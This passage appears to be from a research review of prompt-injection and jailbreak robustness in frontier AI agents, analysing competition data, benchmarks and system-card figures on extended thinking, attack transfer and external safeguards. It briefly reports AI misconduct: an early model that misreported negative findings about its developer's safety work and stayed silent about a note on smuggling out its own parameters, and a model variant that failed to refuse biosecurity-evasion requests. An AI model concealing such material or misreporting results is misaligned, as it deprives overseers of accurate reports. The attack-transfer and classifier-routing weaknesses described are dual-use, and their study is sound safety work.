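| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks that overcome strong safety training exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions, while attacks on vulnerable models often rely on simpler tricks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post from the US government centre that helped with the analysis, likewise suggests that models share such weaknesses. The best example is a group of 63 nearly identical injections, all written by one participant,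 that present the conversation as a simulation with its own controls. They worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

Selection is a simpler possible explanation for the asymmetry in the table, and a smaller benchmark illustrates it. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on the same 630 injections, placed in copies of popular websites. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked the attacker's button or link. Of the 630 injections, 80 succeeded against GPT-5 and 273 against DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model.

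Korgul and colleagues report that 88.8% of the attacks that worked on GPT-5 also worked on DeepSeek-R1, but only 26.0% transferred in the other direction. Both figures describe the same 71 attacks:

71/80 = 88.8% and 71/273 = 26.0%

When two models face the same attacks, the transfer rate will always be higher from the model that resisted more of them, whatever the reason for its resistance. Only 104 injections worked on Llama 4 Maverick, and between 57% and 78% of these also worked on each of the other models. By this measure it resembles a robust model. But it completed just 22% of its ordinary tasks, so many attacks may have failed because it was not competent enough to reach or follow them.

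The overlap between GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 is still larger than chance would produce. Of the 80 attacks that worked on GPT-5, 71 also worked on DeepSeek-R1, compared with about 35 if the two models' failures were unrelated. Some of the same cases were evidently difficult for both models. The wording of the attacks may have had little to do with this, since 77 of GPT-5's 80 failures involved a button and only three involved a link.

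The Gray Swan attacks did not come from a common pool, so the effect of selection is harder to calculate, but it works in the same direction. An attack has to be strong to beat Opus 4.5, and a strong attack will do well against other models even if it exploits the same kind of weakness as a weaker one. Opus 4.5 also failed in only about a third of the main scenarios, and those scenarios may be easier to attack on any model. Participants could also adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on another. Some of the 44 attacks may therefore have begun as attacks on weaker models, and those would be expected to succeed on the weaker models.

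The figures are also imprecise because there were only 44 attacks. If the attacks were independent, a measured success rate of 44% would be compatible with a true rate of about 30% to 59%. They were probably not independent, because a few skilled participants supplied most of the successful attacks in the competition.

There is stronger evidence that Opus 4.5 resists attacks made for other models. About 67 of the 2,679 attacks (2.5%) worked on it. At least 22 of those 67 were among the 44 that had beaten it before, so fewer than 2% of the other attacks worked. Many of the other attacks were made for vulnerable models and may have been weak, but attacks that had beaten GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 worked on Opus 4.5 at most 5% of the time.

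### Capability and thinking

If general competence makes models robust, more capable models should resist attacks better. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Attacks tended to succeed less often against more capable models (correlation −0.31), but if the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would still arise by chance about 30% of the time (p = 0.3). With only 13 models, the result is compatible with anything from a large benefit of capability (−0.74) to a small disadvantage (+0.29), so it is poor evidence that capability makes no difference.

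Differences between developers are easier to see. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Among the Claude models, the more capable ones were more robust, with attack success rates of 0.5% for Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5. Haiku was the least robust even though it was the only one of the three with thinking on. This ordering fits the idea that capability helps when models have similar training, though Anthropic may not have trained all three alike.

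In the transfer tests, attacks succeeded 35% of the time against a version of Kimi K2 without thinking and 30% of the time against the version with thinking. The true difference may be larger, because the set included 211 attacks that had already succeeded against the thinking version and none that people had made for the non-thinking version. But Moonshot released the two as separate models, so their training probably differs as well.

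Thinking helped less in the 2025 competition. It made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust, but longer reasoning barely helped o3-mini. Capability didn't reliably predict robustness either. The organisers describe o3-mini and o4-mini as similarly capable but very different in robustness, and GPT-4.5 was not much more robust than GPT-4o, despite being far larger and doing better on ordinary tests.

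Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, reached a more favourable conclusion about reasoning. They collected 194,331 attacks from players of an online game in which people try to break AI agents. They kept the 210 attacks that scored best on average across seven models, so their benchmark mainly measures resistance to attacks that transfer well. Turning on reasoning made most models more secure, but not two very small ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 Nano. Larger models were modestly more secure than smaller ones when reasoning was on, mostly between the smallest models and the next size up, but had no clear advantage when it was off.

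Bazinska and colleagues note that their finding on reasoning contradicts the 2025 competition's results. This may be partly due to how they chose the attacks. At least four of the seven models they used for the selection were not reasoning models, so the benchmark favours attacks that suit non-reasoning models. It uses the same attacks when reasoning is turned on. An attacker who practised against the reasoning version might remove some of its advantage.

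They also found that more capable models were generally more secure, but the two most capable models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, ranked only 8th and 14th for security.

The *INFUSE* benchmark of Nguyen and colleagues, from October 2026, covers a wider range of models (19). The correlation between attack success and MMLU-Pro scores was −0.28, apparently calculated without GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. Newer models were not consistently more robust. Attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 12.6% against the later GPT-5.4, but in Google's Flash-Lite series the rate rose from 17.6% for version 2.5 to 41.9% for version 3.1.

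Some low attack success rates may reflect a lack of ability, as with Llama 4 Maverick. Attacks succeeded against GPT-3.5 Turbo only 16.8% of the time, less often than against GPT-5, but GPT-3.5 Turbo completed just 17.5% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 92.5% for GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate in the benchmark, 3.2%, but the researchers warn against treating this figure as robustness because their spending limit cut off many of its runs.

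An attack on an agent may not carry over when the same model runs in different software, meaning the program that gives the model tools and passes on their results. Nguyen and colleagues repeated successful attacks with the same model and task in two commercial programs, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Of 456 attacks, 102 (22.4%) worked again. Some would probably have failed on a second try in the original program too, but a drop this large suggests that measured robustness depends partly on the software around the model.

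### What transfer can reveal about the source of robustness

A model that resists attacks made for other models has learned more than how to resist the specific attacks used against it. But this broader resistance could come from varied adversarial training or from a better understanding of its situation, and the transfer rate will look the same either way.

It is also unclear how new the attacks were to the models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the sponsors of the 2025 competition. After the 2026 competition, Gray Swan gave developers the attacks on their own models to help them make the models more robust. If a developer trains a model on attacks from one competition, the model may do well in the next because participants reuse the same ideas.

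A low transfer rate is also weak evidence of how well a model would resist an attacker who adapts to it. The attackers that rarely beat GPT-5.6 Luna had not trained against it. Yin and colleagues' attacker trained against its target, the more capable GPT-5.6 Terra, and succeeded far more often, though on different test cases.

The most informative experiment would test one set of parameters with thinking on and off, and give attackers equal time against each version. Researchers could compare how often the attacks succeed on the version they were made for and how well they transfer. They would need both measures because selection can make attacks on the more robust version appear to transfer better, a problem that also affected OpenAI's comparison of reasoning levels. Dziemian and colleagues plan to test models with and without thinking in their next competition.

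## Successive frontier models with and without extended thinking, November 2025 to December 2026

Anthropic has run a version of this experiment since November 2025. Its system cards often give attack success rates for the same model with extended thinking on and off, with up to 200 attempts at each scenario. The attacker is not trained separately against each setting, so the test is less strict than the ideal one. The cards also show how robustness changes from one model to the next, but Anthropic and Gray Swan kept replacing attackers and benchmarks as models improved, so figures are comparable only if they come from the same version of a test.

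### Repeated attempts against Opus 4.5

Gray Swan built its Agent Red Teaming benchmark (ART) from attacks that people had tried against AI agents in its online arena. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan kept attacks that worked on several models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates for Opus 4.5 of 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63.0% at 100. Rates for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 went as high as 92%.

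If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, an attacker would succeed 38% of the time with ten attempts and 99% of the time with 100. The measured rate is close to 38% at ten attempts but far below 99% at 100.

The likely reason is that some goals are much harder to achieve than others. Suppose that Opus 4.5 resisted every attack on 37% of the goals, and that each attempt at the rest had a 7.5% chance of success. The average success rate would then be 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 63% for 100, almost exactly as measured. The attacks also came from a fixed collection, and many of them probably used the same idea. A model that resists one version of an idea will often resist the next, so 100 such attacks are less likely to produce a success than 100 independent ones.

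The share of unbroken goals fell from 66.4% to 37.0% when the number of attempts rose from 10 to 100. If another tenfold increase reduced the share by the same proportion, as in the power law that Feng and colleagues derived, 1,000 attempts would leave about 21% unbroken. The three published figures don't establish that the remaining 37% of goals were safe, because they are consistent both with a core of goals on which the model never fails and with a persistent attacker continuing to make progress.

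The figures probably cover every kind of attack in ART, including jailbreaks and users' attempts to override the model's instructions. In February 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gave a rate of only 16.5% for Opus 4.5 at 100 attempts. Opus 4.5 had not changed, but Anthropic was now reporting only prompt injections from third parties and had worked with Gray Swan to correct grading errors.

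### Thinking on and off in three kinds of work

The Opus 4.6 card compares three Claude models on coding, computer use and browsing. Shade had 200 attempts at each coding and computer-use scenario, and Anthropic's own attacker had ten attempts at each of 389 browser scenarios. Each cell of the table gives the attack success rate with extended thinking, then without it. All the figures are for models without external safeguards.

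| Test | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 1 attempt | 18.3%, 31.6% | 0.3%, 0.7% | 0.0%, 0.0% |
| Coding, 200 attempts | 70.0%, 87.5% | 10.0%, 17.5% | 0.0%, 0.0% |
| Computer use, 1 attempt | 41.8%, 19.0% | 28.0%, 35.4% | 17.8%, 20.0% |
| Computer use, 200 attempts | 92.9%, 92.9% | 78.6%, 85.7% | 78.6%, 85.7% |
| Browser, share of attempts | 20.45%, 16.23% | 6.40%, 5.06% | 0.29%, 0.49% |
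| Browser, share of scenarios | 54.24%, 49.36% | 18.77%, 16.20% | 2.06%, 2.83% |

Extended thinking made models more robust in coding wherever there was room for improvement. In the browser, it made the two older models slightly easier to attack and Opus 4.6 slightly harder, but the differences are small. The exception is Sonnet 4.5 in computer use, where thinking more than doubled the success rate of a single attack attempt.

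That result depended on the attacker. In November 2025, an earlier version of Shade had succeeded against Sonnet 4.5 in 14.2% of single attempts with extended thinking and 28.4% without. When Gray Swan replaced it with a stronger version, the rate with thinking rose to 41.8%, but the rate without thinking fell to 19.0%. If the new version were simply a better attacker, both rates should have risen.

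One possible explanation is that Gray Swan developed the new attacks mainly against models that were thinking. Anthropic had asked for a stronger attacker because Opus 4.5 with thinking had stopped every attack by the old one. But this explanation fits Opus 4.5 poorly, since thinking still helped it a little against the new attacker. Another possibility is that thinking made Sonnet 4.5 better at carrying out the attacker's instructions, as OpenAI had seen with o1 when an attack required multiplication. But that alone cannot explain why thinking had protected Sonnet 4.5 from the old attacker.

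The percentages in the computer-use rows are consistent with 14 scenarios, the number Anthropic gives in later cards. With so few scenarios, the average attack success rate for a single attempt would also rise a lot if thinking made Sonnet 4.5 much more vulnerable in just a few of them. After 200 attempts, Shade had broken 13 of the 14 scenarios both with and without thinking.

### What changed between the models

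Changing the model often made far more difference than turning on thinking. Opus 4.6 was released about three months after Opus 4.5, and with thinking on, the share of browser attacks that succeeded fell from 6.40% to 0.29%, a factor of 22. Anthropic describes Opus 4.6 as an upgrade in nearly all respects, but about level with Opus 4.5 or slightly behind it on a few tests of ability. A gain in ability of that size seems unlikely to explain such a large drop in successful attacks.

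The improvement was also uneven. Against the stronger computer-use attacker, the single-attempt success rate fell only from 28.0% to 17.8%, and Shade still broke 11 of the 14 scenarios within 200 attempts. Anthropic had been measuring browser attacks with its own evaluation since the launch of Opus 4.5, while the computer-use attacker was new. Training aimed at familiar kinds of attack would produce this pattern, although Anthropic does not say what it changed.

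Anthropic had already taken specific measures against prompt injection in Opus 4.5, and these seem to have had a side effect. In a simulated search, an early version of the model misreported negative results about Anthropic's safety work. In another test, it found a note, supposedly from an earlier copy of itself, about how to smuggle out its own parameters, and did not mention it. Anthropic believes the measures against prompt injection best explain both cases.

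The model had apparently learned not to mention suspicious material, when it only needed to avoid obeying it. Users would usually want to know if their agent found an injection, and an agent that understood why injections are dangerous could refuse the instruction and report it. Extended thinking was off in both cases, so they do not show whether the model would have realized with more reasoning that it should report the injection.

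### The ART result for Opus 4.6

On the regraded version of ART, thinking made Opus 4.6 less robust. With 100 attempts, attackers succeeded 21.7% of the time with thinking and 14.8% without. Anthropic could not examine the cause because Gray Swan keeps the scenarios and the model's outputs private. Anthropic says the pattern did not appear in its other tests of Opus 4.6, and the table above confirms this.

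Anthropic also writes that thinking had made earlier Claude models more robust to prompt injection. That may be true on ART, but in Anthropic's own browser tests, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 were slightly less robust with thinking, as was Sonnet 4.5 in the computer-use test. The ART finding is therefore less anomalous than Anthropic suggests.

The 6.9-point gap could be due to chance. The benchmark had 19 scenarios, so each one makes up about 5 percentage points of the average, and the gap is equivalent to little more than one scenario. Gray Swan later corrected some mislabelled thinking settings, but that error is unlikely to have caused the gap because it concerned the Claude 5 models.

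The effect may also be real. Gray Swan selected attacks that worked on several models, which may have favoured injections that look like a sensible part of the user's task, like those that misled GPT-5 in the *INFUSE* tests. A model that thinks for longer has more opportunity to find such an injection reasonable. Nobody has published a test of this explanation on Opus 4.6, and with so few scenarios, chance is at least as plausible.

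### How a solved benchmark can mislead

Extended thinking had looked like a complete defence before Gray Swan built the stronger computer-use attacker. In November 2025, Shade broke 28.6% of the scenarios against Opus 4.5 without thinking and none with it. With thinking, all of the roughly 2,800 attempts failed (200 in each of 14 scenarios), which would normally imply a true success rate of at most about 0.1% per attempt.

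The stronger attacker then succeeded in 28.0% of single attempts against the same model with thinking on, and in 78.6% of the scenarios within 200 attempts. The earlier estimate of 0.1% was valid only for the earlier attacker. More attempts by that attacker would have made the estimate more precise, but no closer to the stronger attacker's success rate.

Most of the apparent benefit of thinking disappeared too. Against the old attacker, Opus 4.5 lost four scenarios without thinking, and thinking protected all four. Against the new attacker, it lost 12 scenarios without thinking and 11 with it. The result for Opus 4.6 was the same.

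A developer learns little from a test once its model reaches a 0% attack success rate. The model may be able to resist much stronger attacks, or a small change to the attack may be enough to break it. The developer may also have trained the model on similar attacks, in which case the result mainly confirms that the training worked. Updating the attacker shows which of these is true, but it also makes new results hard to compare with earlier ones. A higher attack success rate for a newer model then doesn't necessarily mean that the model is less robust.

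Coding went through the same cycle. Opus 4.6 scored 0% in every coding test in February 2026. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the number of scenarios, out of 40, in which the older and newer coding versions of Shade broke four recent models with thinking on.

| Model | Scenarios broken by the older Shade | Scenarios broken by the newer Shade |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 7 | 36 |
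| Opus 5 | 27 | 40 |
| Fable 5 | 31 | 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | 31 | 38 |

Sonnet 5 looked far more robust than the other models until a better attacker reduced its lead to a few scenarios. It kept a clearer advantage on single attempts, where the newer version of Shade succeeded 19.47% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 90.93% of the time against Opus 5.

### A smaller model that did better in the browser

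In July 2026, Anthropic published the results of browser attacks on four models in the card for Claude Opus 5. Professional red-teamers supplied the attacks, which reached the models through 129 web environments kept out of training. The models ran in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product in which an agent does office work. Each environment allowed ten attempts, and Anthropic switched off its external safeguards for the comparison.

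| Model | Attempts and environments, with thinking | Attempts and environments, labelled "without thinking" |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5%, 81 of 129 | 17.8%, 60 of 129 |
| Opus 5 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 4.30%, 15 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93%, 9 of 129 | 1.01%, 7 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7%, 71 of 129 | Not reported |

Attacks succeeded 32 times as often against Mythos 5 as against Sonnet 5, even though Mythos 5 is the more capable model. If robustness came mainly from general ability, Mythos 5 should have been the more robust of the two. Sonnet 5's resistance does not seem to come from being unable to carry out injected instructions, since the newer Shade got it to do so in 36 of 40 coding scenarios.

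In its June 2026 card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic rates the model below recent Opus and Mythos models on alignment but singles out prompt injection as an area of particular improvement. Better overall alignment therefore can't explain Sonnet 5's better result either. Its resistance to injections improved separately, which could have happened if Anthropic had trained for it directly.

The advantage did not extend to every test. Anthropic also reports that Shade succeeded in 0.82% of computer-use attempts against Mythos 5 and 2.25% against Sonnet 5. In coding, the older version of Shade had about the same low success rate against both. A month earlier, Anthropic had announced that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an external Gray Swan benchmark. A model with a general understanding of injections should recognise them in a web page as well as in a file of code, so these large differences between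 settings suggest that each model had learned to resist particular kinds of attack.

The origin of the attacks may also matter. Anthropic says the attacks in a newer set of browser tests, from September, were first developed on Opus 4.7 and then tried on other models. If the July attacks also came from Opus 4.7, its successor Opus 4.8 would be especially exposed to them, and Mythos 5 could have been exposed too if it resembled Opus 4.7 more closely than Sonnet 5 did. The result would then partly measure how well attacks transfer between similar models.

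The size of some differences depends on whether one counts attempts or environments. Sonnet 5 seems four times as robust as Opus 5 by attempts, with about 12 failures compared with 48, but it failed in nearly as many environments, 9 compared with 11. Most of Opus 5's failures were repeated ones in the same few environments. An attacker with ten attempts at each environment would do almost as well against Sonnet 5 as against Opus 5.

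Opus 5 was a large improvement on Opus 4.8, but not in every kind of rule-following. Anthropic reports in the same card that Opus 5 ignored explicit constraints about as often as Opus 4.8 and slightly more often than Mythos 5.

### Which runs really had thinking off

In the browser, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 81 environments with extended thinking and 60 without, a difference too large to be due to chance alone. In coding, thinking had the opposite effect, reducing the share of attempts that succeeded from 17.44% to 7.03%. In computer use, there was little difference.

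The figures for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in the browser need more caution. In September, Anthropic wrote that thinking cannot be switched off in Claude Cowork, the product used for those tests in July, so it is unclear what the label "without thinking" meant in them. The two columns are almost the same for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, as they would be if the models had been thinking in both. The columns do differ for Opus 4.8, so something about its two runs must have differed.

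The error that Gray Swan corrected affected the July coding and computer-use tests. Anthropic had changed the default for its newest models so that they could think unless the tester explicitly forbade it. In the corrected computer-use results, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 were both more robust with thinking. Shade succeeded in 0.18% of attempts against Opus 5 with thinking, breaking one of the 14 scenarios, and in 3.57% without, breaking four. Against Sonnet 5, it succeeded in 2.25% of attempts with thinking, breaking four scenarios, and in 4.86% without, breaking seven.

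The mistake also shows roughly how much such figures vary. In July, Anthropic reported a rate of 6.04% for Sonnet 5 "without thinking" in computer use, but the model had been free to think. Two runs that both allowed thinking thus gave 2.25% and 6.04%, a wider gap than the corrected one between thinking and not thinking. The runs were not identical, because the model chose when to think in the mislabelled one. Still, a factor of two on 14 scenarios is weak evidence.

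Tests with the newer coding attacker provide stronger evidence that thinking can help. The attacker made 8,000 attempts in each setting and succeeded about half as often against Sonnet 5 with thinking on as with it off. None of Sonnet 5's coding requests went to another model. But the attacker still broke 36 of the 40 scenarios with thinking on, compared with all 40 with it off. Thinking made Sonnet 5 fail less often in each scenario, but 200 attempts were usually still enough to find a failure.

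### Gray Swan's newer benchmark

By mid-2026, Anthropic had stopped reporting ART because its models had achieved near-perfect scores for several releases. It switched to Gray Swan's benchmark of prompt injections written by competition participants, with at most 15 attempts per scenario. All the models had extended thinking on, so the results show differences between models but not the effect of thinking.

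The July version had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. The attack success rates at 15 attempts were 5.9% for Sonnet 5, 5.5% for Opus 4.8, 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 2.0% for Opus 5. The best model from another company, Muse Spark, had a rate of 16.5%, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had rates of about 20%.

Anthropic also gives single-attempt rates, which provide another way to check whether attempts are independent. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one in fifteen would succeed 38% of the time, nearly twice the measured 20.0%. As with ART, the gap is probably because some scenarios are harder than others.

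In September, Gray Swan's benchmark had 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. On this version, the attack success rate for Opus 5 was 4.8%, more than twice its July figure. The rate was 6.5% for Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with more safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol on a nearly identical set of 1,810 attacks. The rates for Opus 5 and Sol were higher than in July because the benchmark had become harder, so comparing July figures with September ones would make every newer model look worse than it is.

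In the September version, the newest models did best. Fable 5.1 had a rate of 1.0%, compared with 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. Most of the other non-Claude models Anthropic lists had rates between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1 was mainly vulnerable in computer use, where its rate was 4.1%, and no attack on it succeeded in the tool-use scenarios.

Fable 5.1 is both more capable and more robust than Fable 5 on this benchmark, as one would expect if general ability protects models. But its greater ability did not make up for whatever had weakened its refusals of harmful requests. Anthropic found that the underlying model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It also accepted users' unverifiable claims of permission more readily than Opus 5 did. Franco's red-teaming had found a similar decline in resistance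 to persuasion.

### Safeguards that add protection and safeguards that remove it

Commercial agents usually have safeguards outside the model. In several products, Anthropic runs small classifiers, which it calls probes, to check incoming material for injections before the model acts on it. A stronger setting, called auto mode, adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. These safeguards can make a weak model safe to use without making the model itself more robust.

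In the February 2026 browser tests, with thinking off, attackers succeeded in 49.36% of scenarios against Sonnet 4.5 and 2.83% against Opus 4.6. Anthropic's updated safeguards reduced these rates to 2.06% and 0.77%, or about eight and three of the 389 scenarios, removing nearly all of the difference between the models. The previous safeguards stopped slightly more attacks, but Anthropic reports that the updated ones raised one-fifteenth as many false alarms in real use.

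Auto mode did even better in July, reducing the number of browser environments in which Opus 4.8 with thinking failed from 81 of 129 to one. No attacks succeeded against the other three models. These results do not show what an attacker could do after studying auto mode.

Results are worse against the stronger coding attacker. When Shade attacked Opus 5 with thinking, probes cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 90.93% to 18.21%, but Shade still broke all 40 scenarios within 200 attempts. For Fable 5.1, probes cut the share from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the number of broken scenarios fell only from 38 to 36.

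One of Anthropic's safeguards made its models easier to attack. Fable 5 and Opus 5 run with classifiers that look for dangerous requests about hacking or biology. When the hacking classifier flags a request, the system sends it to the older Opus 4.8. This is meant to keep the most capable models from helping criminals, but Opus 4.8 is more vulnerable to prompt injection. In September, Anthropic included these transfers in its Shade tests for the first time. The table compares the September results for the older coding attacker with those from July.

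| Model, with thinking | Successful attempts in July, without transfers | Successful attempts in September, with transfers | Requests answered by Opus 4.8 in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 in July, Fable 5 in September | 0.45% | 9.70% | 99% |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 2.68% | 57% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.3% | None |

Sonnet 5 never passed a request to another model, and its result stayed the same. The other two lost much of their robustness because another model answered requests for them. The July test had found almost no difference between the underlying models of Fable 5 and Sonnet 5, but the September figures alone could give the impression that Fable 5 was 30 times easier to attack.

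The newer coding attacker had the same effect on Fable 5.1. All its successes came from the requests that Opus 4.8 answered, about 64% of the total. It never succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The classifier had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking, which probably included many of the most effective injections, so the zero success rate comes from an easier set of attacks than the other models faced.

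Transfers were rarer in the September browser tests, so one can roughly separate the two models. Fable 5.1 passed 11% of its 1,100 attempts to Opus 4.8, and 20 of those attacks succeeded, or about 17%. Of the roughly 920 attempts it handled without any transfer, eight succeeded, or just under 1%. The published total of 2.64%, which describes the product with its probes and auto mode switched off, understates the newer model's robustness. The same selection problem applies, though probably less strongly, because the classifier removed far fewer attempts.

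### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI continued training against GPT-Red for GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's internal tests, the share of indirect injections that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of 18. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate at 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra. If the attempts were independent, the success rate per attempt would have fallen by a factor of about 3.5.

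The gain was larger against the attacker that OpenAI used in training, as one would expect from trained-in robustness. The gain on attacks written by people is more interesting, because GPT-5.6 Sol had barely improved on them. Something in the next round of development carried over much better to attacks from another source.

It is difficult to say what caused Astra's improvement. OpenAI may have made the training attacks more varied, and Astra is also a more capable model. OpenAI writes that it teaches Astra to think through concrete challenges, including how to recognise prompt injections, aiming to develop judgement that carries over to new situations. This training is aimed at attacks, but it partly trains reasoning. Gray Swan also tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, so some of the improvement may come from the safeguards rather than the model.

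For jailbreaks, OpenAI used a better test of durability, keeping some automated attackers out of training and then using them on the finished model. These attackers could converse with Astra and change their strategy based on its replies, and OpenAI describes them as quite different from the attackers used in training. Astra resisted them better than earlier models did. This is good evidence that the improvement extends beyond the attackers in its training, though a gain in general ability could have the same effect.

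OpenAI's static jailbreak tests are less informative about progress. Attacker models wrote the prompts to beat earlier GPT models, so GPT-5.6 Sol was bound to look bad on them. OpenAI acknowledges this. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that had no part in Astra's training, which reduces the risk that Astra had learned that attacker's style, but the older models are still at a disadvantage.

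### Missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes independent testing for biological risks in the weeks before. With the external classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening. GPT-6 Astra had refused such requests in a comparable early test.

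The lapse did not come from a lack of ability. SecureBio found GPT-6.2 Astra highly capable in biology, though the changes from earlier models were mixed. The model could presumably have worked out why the requests were dangerous, but either it did not, or working it out did not affect its answers. Chen and colleagues had found a similar gap between reasoning and refusing in the much smaller DeepSeek models.

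SecureBio reported the problem to OpenAI, which provided an updated variant that refused every request in the test. The variants shared the same underlying model but had different safeguard settings, so OpenAI may have restored the refusals without retraining the model. All the variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so someone testing only the finished product would not have noticed that the model's own refusals were missing.
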